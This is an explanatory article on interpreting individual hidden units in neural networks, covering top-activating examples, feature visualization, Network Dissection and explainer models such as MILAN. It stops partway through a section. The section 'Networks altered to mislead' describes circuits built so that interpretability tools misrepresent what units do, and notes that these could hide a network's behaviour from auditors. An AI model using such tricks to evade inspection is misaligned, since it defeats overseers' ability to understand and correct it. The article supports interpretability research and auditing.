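# Methods for interpreting individual hidden units in deep neural networks

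## What is a hidden unit, and what would explain it?

A deep neural network uses many layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. A training procedure sets the numbers in that arithmetic automatically, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. A hidden unit is a number that the network computes between input and output, and training doesn't label what it represents. Interpreting a hidden unit means finding that out, for instance by checking whether it rises when a picture contains a curve or when a sentence mentions a month.

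This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. There is a lot to explain because a single language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, the most studied kind of hidden unit. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). Qwen3-8B, a more recent and still fairly small model from Alibaba, has 442,368, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues them individually.

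### One neuron, worked by hand

A neuron computes in two steps. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. With three inputs:

activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

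Suppose the inputs are the brightness of three neighbouring points in a photograph, from left to right, the weights are −1, 0 and 1, and the bias is −1.

- Brightness 1, 3, 6 gives −1 + 0 + 6 − 1 = 4, and ReLU leaves it at 4.
- Brightness 5, 5, 5 gives −5 + 0 + 5 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.
- Brightness 6, 3, 1 gives −6 + 0 + 1 − 1 = −6, which also becomes 0.

The neuron's output is its activation on that input. This neuron is active where the picture gets brighter from left to right and inactive on the other two patches, so "dark-to-light edge" is a fair explanation. We can read this off the weights only because we know what the inputs mean. In a deep network, though, most neurons take their inputs from other neurons, whose meanings are also unknown.

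### Channels, MLP neurons and poles

Image networks usually apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Applying the edge neuron above across a whole photograph produces a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers tend to treat a channel as one unit because its weights are the same everywhere. Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes each neuron in that network as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, followed by ReLU. The link between two channels can be a 5×5 grid of weights, where a positive weight means that activity at that position in the earlier channel excites the later one. For a channel that detects curves, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights laid out in the shape of the curve.

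Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Feldhus and Kopf write the MLP block as

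h = act(x W₁) W₂

where x is the token's current list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and act is the nonlinear function. The list in the middle, between W₁ and W₂, is typically four times as long as x, and each entry in it is a neuron. One column of W₁ holds the neuron's input weights. One row of W₂ holds its output weights, a fixed vector that the block multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise define a network's neurons as the hidden units of its MLP layers. "Hidden unit" is the wider term, and also covers image channels and the features that an added model finds.

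Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. That suits ReLU. It suits many current language models less well, because their neurons are gated. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, which yield two sums, a gate value g and an "in" value u. In the SwiGLU version, which Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set out neuron by neuron, the activation is Swish(g) · u, with Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), a smooth relative of ReLU. Four cases show what follows:

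| Gate value g | In value u | Swish(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

A positive gate value lets u through at nearly full strength, whatever u's sign, while a clearly negative one blocks almost all of it. The activation can therefore be large and negative, in which case it adds the reverse of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron's two poles may need two explanations.

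There is some evidence that negative activations matter. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, among the neurons it identified as specific to English, 63–72% had a negative average activation on English text. Neurons with positive activations helped the model produce English, while those with negative activations helped switch it to another language. These were different neurons, so the result shows that negative activations have a function of their own, but not how often a single neuron has one function when positive and another when negative.

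Gerstner and Schütze examined an even messier neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B. Its output vector points towards the word "again", and both its sets of input weights point away from that word. Because the two sets are so alike, one would expect g and u to share a sign, making the activation positive. But in 67.7% of cases g was positive and u negative, so the activation was negative. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later". When "again" was a likely next word, g and u were both negative, which gives a positive activation. A tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed these cases.

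### Why look at single neurons at all?

For a given input, the activations of a layer of a thousand neurons are a point in a thousand-dimensional space. We can describe that point along any set of axes, so it is not obvious why the axes that correspond to individual neurons should mean anything.

If layers only took weighted sums, there would be no reason to single out individual neurons. One could replace the axes with others and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, without changing the network's behaviour. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lays out this argument. The nonlinear function prevents such a replacement because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have sums of 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of about 2.83 and 1.41. Both are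 positive, so ReLU changes neither, and turning the axes back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0.

An MLP block applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, whereas no such function acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the neuron axes as privileged by construction in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Even in the residual stream, they found that the model's own axes matched those of other models slightly better than randomly rotated axes did, with an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25. The nonlinearity is a reason to look at neurons first, but de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues also warn that a privileged axis need not have a single meaning.

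Some hidden units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues report, for example, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network with more features to store than neurons gives the features overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known examples and that about 90% of neuron poles in one large language model have one main job, an estimate he calls preliminary. Researchers who do not trust neurons as units of analysis usually turn to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an added model that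 rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. An SAE feature is also a hidden unit, so it needs an explanation too.

### Three questions about a unit

"What does this unit mean?" runs together at least three questions:

- The input question: which inputs excite the unit?
- The output question: what does the unit do to the network's output when it is active?
- The role question: what part does it play in a larger computation, that is, which earlier units drive it and which later units make use of it?

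Gerstner and Schütze estimate that most research on neurons has probably gone into the input question. To answer it, researchers run the network on many texts or images and look at the top-activating examples, those on which the unit's activation is highest. For the output question, they can inspect the output weights, or intervene by replacing the activation with zero or some other value and seeing what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if the unit has several meanings, the intervention disturbs them all at once. Answering the role question requires finding a circuit, a set of units and the weights between them that together carry out some task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace such circuits through MLP neurons.

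Sometimes the answers are consistent with one another, as they are for the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Each detector is active on curves of a particular orientation. The network builds these detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, and the later units that depend on them detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand to follow this account and got units that closely mimicked the originals.

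However, a correct description of what activates a unit may not describe how the unit affects the output. Imagine a neuron in an English-language chatbot whose top-activating examples all end in a French phrase, such as "raison d'être", "fait accompli" or "je ne sais quoi". The description "French phrases in English text" predicts the neuron's activation almost perfectly, so it correctly answers the question of what activates the neuron. Suppose the chatbot also sometimes drifts into French when it shouldn't. Its developer concludes that this neuron makes the model write French, and sets the neuron's activation to zero.

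The neuron in fact pushes the model back towards English, so the drift into French gets worse when the developer removes it. A language model gives every possible next token a score and favours the highest. For each unit of activation, this neuron adds 0.4 to the score of "the" and subtracts 0.6 from the score of "le". After a French phrase its activation is 5, which raises "the" from 6 to 8 and lowers "le" from 7 to 4. Between those two words alone, the chance of "le" is about 2% with the neuron and 73% without it.

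The two answers can also differ for real neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that adds the name "John" to the output both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Someone who looked only at these two inputs might well call the neuron polysemantic, even though it adds the same name in both cases. How many meanings a unit has can thus depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its output.

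### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the unit computes and causes. The explanation "This neuron makes the model write French" is very plausible given the examples, but it is false.

Plausible explanations are easy to produce. People shown a dozen texts will usually find something the texts have in common, and a language model will find it faster and phrase it better. Feldhus and Kopf note that free-text explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but come without any guarantee of faithfulness. Establishing faithfulness requires a test that the explanation could fail, such as a prediction about new inputs or about the effect of an intervention. The test must also suit the question. The French description would pass any number of tests on new inputs, but those tests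 would not show what the neuron does to the output.

An explanation can also be faithful but incomplete. Olah and colleagues concede that their case for the curve detectors does not fully rule out some rare second stimulus that also activates them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar worry from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that one may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that the picture is complete.

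The discussion so far assumes a trained network, but interpretability can also be built into the design. In a concept bottleneck, for example, designers train the units of one layer to stand for concepts named in advance, such as "red wing", and the prediction must pass through that layer. A less restrictive approach changes the network's arithmetic without specifying what each unit should stand for. The SoLU activation function, x · softmax(x), makes neurons in a layer compete so that fewer are active together. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), this encourages each neuron to respond to one concept. Interpretable design can also be combined with changes after training, as in *MonoQPM* (2026), which starts from a classifier with an interpretable structure and then splits the trained features that still respond to unrelated things.

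Explaining a network after training doesn't change its behaviour, but the explanation may be wrong. Building interpretability into the network constrains what it can learn, which could reduce accuracy. The resulting explanations may also be unfaithful, because a unit that the designer labels "red wing" may have learned to track something else that tends to accompany red wings.

### What unit-level explanations are for

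The most immediate use is finding errors that ordinary testing would miss. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image classifier that told woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles, so pasting noodles into the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time. The researchers found this with a map of many neurons acting together, so it supports looking inside a network more than studying one unit at a time. A second use is auditing. Engineers can review the paths through critical conventional software before they release it, but they have had little comparable for neural networks. A third use, still a hope, is editing. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary on Cammarata's essay, imagines developers switching off the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, and watching its internals for signs of either while it is in use. Editing is the most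 demanding use, because a developer who switches off a unit based on a description of its inputs may get the opposite of what was intended, as with the French phrases.

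## What do the inputs that excite a unit reveal?

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually begin with the inputs that excite it most. They can search a dataset for them, generate them, or check where the unit is active in a set of labelled images. These methods come mostly from work on image networks and don't need a language model to write descriptions. They are fairly informative about a unit's strongest activations, but those are only a small part of its behaviour.

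### Top-activating examples

The simplest procedure is to look at the examples in a dataset that activate a unit most. It works for any network and doesn't require guessing what the unit might mean. For an image channel, researchers often average the activations over all positions to get one number per image.

The main drawback of looking at the photographs that most excite a unit is that things occur together in real images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. The sample is also very small and extreme. ImageNet, the photo collection behind many image classifiers, has about 1.2 million images, and looking at the top nine reveals nothing about the images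 on which the unit reaches half its maximum.

### Feature visualization

Instead of searching for an exciting image, one can make one. Training a network changes its weights to suit the images. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, looking for

x* = the image x that maximizes a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty on images with unwanted properties, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect this quantity, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it. This is gradient ascent.

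The edge neuron from the previous section, with weights −1, 0 and 1 and bias −1, shows how the method works. Suppose brightness can range from 0 to 10 and the search starts at 4, 5, 6, where the activation is 1. Raising the left point lowers the activation, raising the right point increases it, and changing the middle point has no effect. One step of size 1 changes the points to 3, 5, 7 and raises the activation to 3. The search ends at 0, 5, 10 with an activation of 9. The final image shows the edge at full contrast, with the middle point unchanged. The method's supposed advantage over photographs is that it should add only what the unit responds to.

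In a deep network, plain gradient ascent tends to produce noisy patterns that excite the unit but that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore use regularizers, constraints that favour more readable images. They may shift and rotate the image at random during the search, so that the pattern must still excite the unit when it moves slightly. A diversity term makes several images of the same unit differ, in case the unit responds to more than one thing. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trace the method to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. Most of the experiments below use a version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017.

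Researchers chose the regularizers because they make the pictures look better, but a better-looking picture may show less accurately what excites the unit.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Both procedures leave it to the viewer to name what the images have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming and gave each name a score. Their procedure for an image channel is as follows:

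1. Assemble images in which people have labelled the concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. Their dataset, Broden, covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.
2. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
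4. Compare the mask with each concept, over the whole dataset, by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in at least one: IoU = intersection / union.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU as its label, provided the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask has 100 pixels, the label "water" covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both. The union is 100 + 150 − 50 = 200, so the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match.

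The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two masks of 100 pixels each pass it if they share just 8. However, the method keeps scores low, because a unit's mask covers only 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of them, its IoU with the mask cannot be much above 0.1, even if every pixel in the mask falls on the concept. A unit can therefore pass without being a good detector of the concept. It may miss most instances, and much of its mask may lie elsewhere.

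Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels by showing people the image patches that most excited each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asking whether the label described most of them. They only checked units for which people had already endorsed a human-written label. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because they could only come from the Broden dataset, which had few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect.

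Bau and colleagues also used the scores to compare single units with random mixtures of units. They randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's fifth layer, which has 256 channels, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In this layer, at least, individual channels were far easier to label than arbitrary mixtures of them.

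### From labels to formulas

A single label is often too crude. Suppose the example above also has the label "river", which covers 40 pixels, none of them labeled "water", and that 30 of these are in the unit's mask. Of the 190 water and river pixels, 60 are blue, and only 5 of the blue pixels are in the mask.

| Explanation | Pixels covered | Shared with unit's mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
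| water | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| river | 40 | 30 | 110 | 0.27 |
| water OR river | 190 | 80 | 210 | 0.38 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 130 | 75 | 155 | 0.48 |

Network Dissection would label this unit "river", although "water" accounts for more of its mask. The formulas fit better than either label.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for such formulas automatically. The last formula in the table is their explanation of a real unit, number 483 in the image classifier ResNet-18. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas found so far with every available concept and keeps the ten best results. The search may discard a short formula that could have been extended into the best long one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025)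 introduced a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU.

For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, since the search keeps the shorter formula unless a longer one scores higher. But the formulas did correct some labels. Network Dissection labeled one unit a bullring detector, while the longer formula also included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, and excluded football fields, which suggests that the unit detects sports grounds in general.

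Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. These figures depend on how generously one reads the formula assigned to each unit. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like a list of unrelated things, but Mu and Andreas read it as vertical rails and counted the unit as meaningful. They may well be right, but the overlap score could not confirm it because Broden has no label for vertical rails.

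Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The concepts were mostly individual words and parts of speech. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it pushed the network towards the answer "contradiction". This suggested a way to fool the network. It correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly classified it as a contradiction.

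In this language network, the neurons that were easiest to explain tended to be active when the network did badly (the correlation between a neuron's IoU and the network's accuracy while the neuron was active was −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. A short list of words can summarize a neuron well if the neuron has learned a shortcut such as "nobody means contradiction", so a high IoU doesn't imply that the neuron is doing something sensible.

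*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, objects that Mu and Andreas did not validate whether their formulas were grounded in the network's behaviour. The altered sentences answer this only in part, because they confirm a prediction about the whole network's output but don't show that this neuron was responsible. Mu and Andreas themselves caution against treating an explanation as causal proof.

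The formulas for image units also describe only the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco instead divided a unit's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each.

### Ten curve detectors

Researchers can build strong evidence by combining these procedures with others, as they did for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. In 2020 a team published a long study of ten curve-detecting channels in a single layer, concentrating on one.

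Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with a diversity term that rewarded differences between the images. The top-activating examples also contained curves, but many of them were clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the unit. This showed that the curves in an image had raised the unit's activation.

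One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations. The images came from across the unit's whole activation range, and he sorted them into four groups: curves at the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images without a curve. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation. Curves facing the wrong way produced the most strongly negative sums before ReLU, so they inhibited the unit.

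The team then controlled the input directly. When they rotated an image, one curve detector's activation fell as the next one's rose, and together the detectors covered nearly every orientation. Simple drawings of curves raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. Drawings of angles excited the units less, but activations rose as the researchers rounded off the corners.

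Even this evidence was imperfect. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Because weak activations far outnumbered strong ones, most of the images labelled as curves seemed to fall among the weak or inactive cases, although labelling errors may explain part of this. When the researchers weighted each case by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. Tiny changes to a drawing could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

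The evidence is convincing because each kind has different weaknesses. The drawings rule out the possibility that the unit detects clocks rather than curves, and the photographs show that it also responds to curves in real scenes. But the team spent months studying ten units, having expected to need a week. Curves are also unusually easy to study because one can draw them at any angle and radius. A unit that responds to sarcasm would be harder to test because sarcasm has no properties that are as simple to vary.

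### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If top-activating examples or generated images explain a unit, people who see them should be better at predicting its activation on new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines an explanation's utility as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well reference images help people predict which photographs activate a channel in InceptionV1. In the main experiment, ten participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated a given channel. They were also shown reference images that excited the channel either very strongly or very weakly. The reference images were generated in some trials and photographs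 in others.

Without reference images, participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs, which were meant as a simple baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs.

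Feature visualization helped, but less than the method that takes less compute. Its defenders could reply that the task did not test its real advantage, separating what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment to test this. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to a dog's eye should choose the copy in which the eye was visible.

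Among 323 crowd workers, accuracy was 60% with no reference images and 68% with generated images, an improvement of about 8 percentage points. Photographs and other alternatives gave 66–67%. The difference from generated images was not statistically significant, so there was no evidence that generated images were better at revealing causes.

A larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), also casts doubt on the first experiment's good results. It collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. With photographs as references, participants were about 80% accurate for all nine networks, and slightly less accurate for the newest designs than for InceptionV1.

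Like the first experiment, the larger study initially asked people to tell the most activating images in a dataset from the least activating ones. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder by drawing the images from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell close to chance with generated images, even though the reference images were the same and the unit was still far more active than on most images. People had apparently learned what the most extreme images looked like, but not much about how the unit behaved otherwise.

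Such experiments are also expensive. The same researchers estimate that testing all roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) has since introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results.

### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a generated image could completely misrepresent what a unit responds to. They built a unit that responded to feathers in photographs, but feature visualization of that unit produced a picture of something else, such as a doughnut.

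They began with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a generated image. The classifier's task is easy, since feature visualization starts from noise and never produces anything that looks quite like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time. In simplified form, the rest of the circuit is

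B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

where k is a large number, say 100. For a photograph of feathers with D = 0, F = 8 and E = 1, B is 0 and C is 8, so the final unit A has an activation of 8. For a photograph of a doughnut with D = 8 and F = 0, both B and C are 0, so A is inactive. During feature visualization E is 0. This switches off C and makes A equal to D, so gradient ascent on A draws a doughnut.

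Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a circuit that could make its visualization show another unit's picture or the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues' second trick, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that generated images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. They added components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. In another network, these components made the generated images for all 512 units in a layer almost identical, with no loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide what its network does from an outside auditor.

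Most networks contain no deliberate deception, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether generated images also mislead in an unaltered network, InceptionV1. They examined units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". If the generated picture of a cat shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations from generated pictures matched those from photographs of the same class about as poorly as activations from photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. This casts doubt on generated pictures of whole classes, but it is weaker evidence against pictures for units in early layers, because those pictures pass through fewer layers before reaching the unit.

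Finally, they proved that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal very little about the rest of it. Two units could both peak at 1 on one image and fall to 0 on another, but one might rise gradually between the two images while the other stays near 0 until the image is almost identical to the one at the peak. Feature visualization would give the same result for both units. Without strong assumptions about the unit, it is not guaranteed to predict even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

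The proof concerns guarantees, so it does not show that real units are this unpredictable. The 82% accuracy in the first human experiment suggests that they often aren't, at least for extreme images. But accuracy fell to near chance on slightly less extreme images, as one would expect from a method that finds only a unit's peak activation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside dataset examples.

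### A meaning that changes with the dataset

Examples from a dataset can mislead too, even when nobody has tampered with the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported finding this in unit 221 of the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated the unit were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets.

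To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They chose units at random and showed annotators either the ten sentences from one dataset that most activated a unit or a set of random sentences, without saying which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, but in only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

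Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most activating sentences in one dataset are far from those in another. Within each region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so sentences similar to the most activating one tend to activate the unit strongly too. The top ten sentences may all be about songs because they are close to one another, not because the unit tracks songs. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns.

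Some meanings did stay consistent across datasets. For 1.9% of the unit-word pairs the researchers examined, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the unit's activation rose. This would almost never have happened if the frequencies had varied at random. Such trends across the whole range of activations are easy to miss in a list of ten sentences.

The annotators found patterns just as often, in 82% of sets, when the researchers replaced the single unit with a random mixture of units. In the rotation test on AlexNet, by contrast, mixtures were much harder to label. One possible reason is that the BERT units were entries in the last layer's output, not neurons inside an MLP block, so no nonlinear function acted on each of them separately. It is therefore unclear how strongly the illusion affects MLP neurons. A researcher can check any unit for the illusion by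 comparing its top-activating examples from several datasets.

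## How does a second model write a description of a unit?

An explainer model is a second model that takes inputs that excite a unit in the subject network (the network under study) and writes a short description of what they have in common. It can use concepts outside the fixed lists that Network Dissection and its successors rely on, and it doesn't need a person to name the unit, as top-activating examples and feature visualization do. This makes it practical to describe every neuron in a network. However, most explainer models receive only a unit's strongest activations, so they have the same weaknesses as top-activating examples.

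### Learning from human descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, an explainer model for image networks. Training it required human-written descriptions of units. Ordinary caption datasets were unsuitable because each caption describes one whole image, while MILAN has to describe what certain regions of several images have in common.

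They therefore took about 20,000 units from seven image networks. For each unit, they collected the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in the top 1%. Three crowd workers then each described the set in a sentence. Their descriptions could differ considerably. For one unit in AlexNet, the workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

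Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. The first is a captioning model that estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the regions E would write the description d. The second is a language model that never sees the images. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description that maximizes

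log p(d | E) − w log p(d)

where w sets the size of the penalty on descriptions that people use all the time. Suppose a unit's regions show zebras and tigers, and there are two candidates:

| Description | Probability given these regions | Probability for any unit | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −1.15 |
| striped animals | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −1.38 |

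With w = 1, the score depends only on how much the regions raise a description's probability. The regions make "animals" twice as likely as usual and "striped animals" ten times as likely, so the more specific description scores higher.

Hernandez and colleagues set w to 0.2. The full penalty also discouraged common words such as "the", which tended to make the descriptions clumsy. But with w = 0.2, "animals" would score highest in this example, and "striped animals" would overtake it only if w were above about 0.30. Choosing w is therefore a compromise between specific and fluent descriptions.

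To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues applied it to networks they had left out of its training data and compared its descriptions with human ones. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. On two versions each of AlexNet and ResNet-152, MILAN scored 0.31–0.38. The captioning model without the penalty scored 0.27–0.34, Network Dissection 0.21–0.25, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas 0.01–0.03.

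This comparison favours MILAN, because MILAN learned to write like the crowd workers and a logical formula does not read like a caption. But MILAN's scores also understate the quality of its descriptions. The crowd workers' average agreement with one another was only 0.17–0.27, so even a perfect description would probably score well below 1. Hernandez and colleagues describe the comparison as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that MILAN is useful.

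MILAN also made some mistakes. It described a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes", and a unit whose images showed sea life as "similar color patterns". For another unit, the highlighted regions showed a crowd of spectators, but MILAN described the athletes nearby.

### Using descriptions to audit and edit a network

Once every unit has a description, researchers can search the descriptions for particular words. Hernandez and colleagues did this to audit 12 networks that other researchers had trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect privacy. They looked for units whose descriptions contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", then inspected those units by hand. They found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in similar networks trained on ordinary photographs. A few units in the blurred-face networks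 seemed to respond most strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The true numbers of face detectors may be higher, since the search would miss any that MILAN had described in other words.

The second application was editing. Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images. In the test images, the written name was random and usually wrong. The classifier had learned to rely on the text, so its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text.

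MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units it examined. Hernandez and colleagues removed these units one after another, starting with those whose individual removal reduced accuracy on ordinary images least. Removing 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they repeated the procedure on all units, without the descriptions, the gain was less than 1 point.

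This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions were useful for an intervention, even though they covered only what excites each unit. However, the gain recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop removing units. When they didn't use the images for that decision, the gain was 3.1 points.

### Describing image units without training a new model

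MILAN can only be as good as the human descriptions it learned from. Two later methods use general-purpose models instead. The first is CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, explain how it works. The user supplies a collection of images and a list of concepts, neither of which needs labels. CLIP scores every image against every concept, and the method picks the concept whose scores across the images most resemble the unit's activations. For example:

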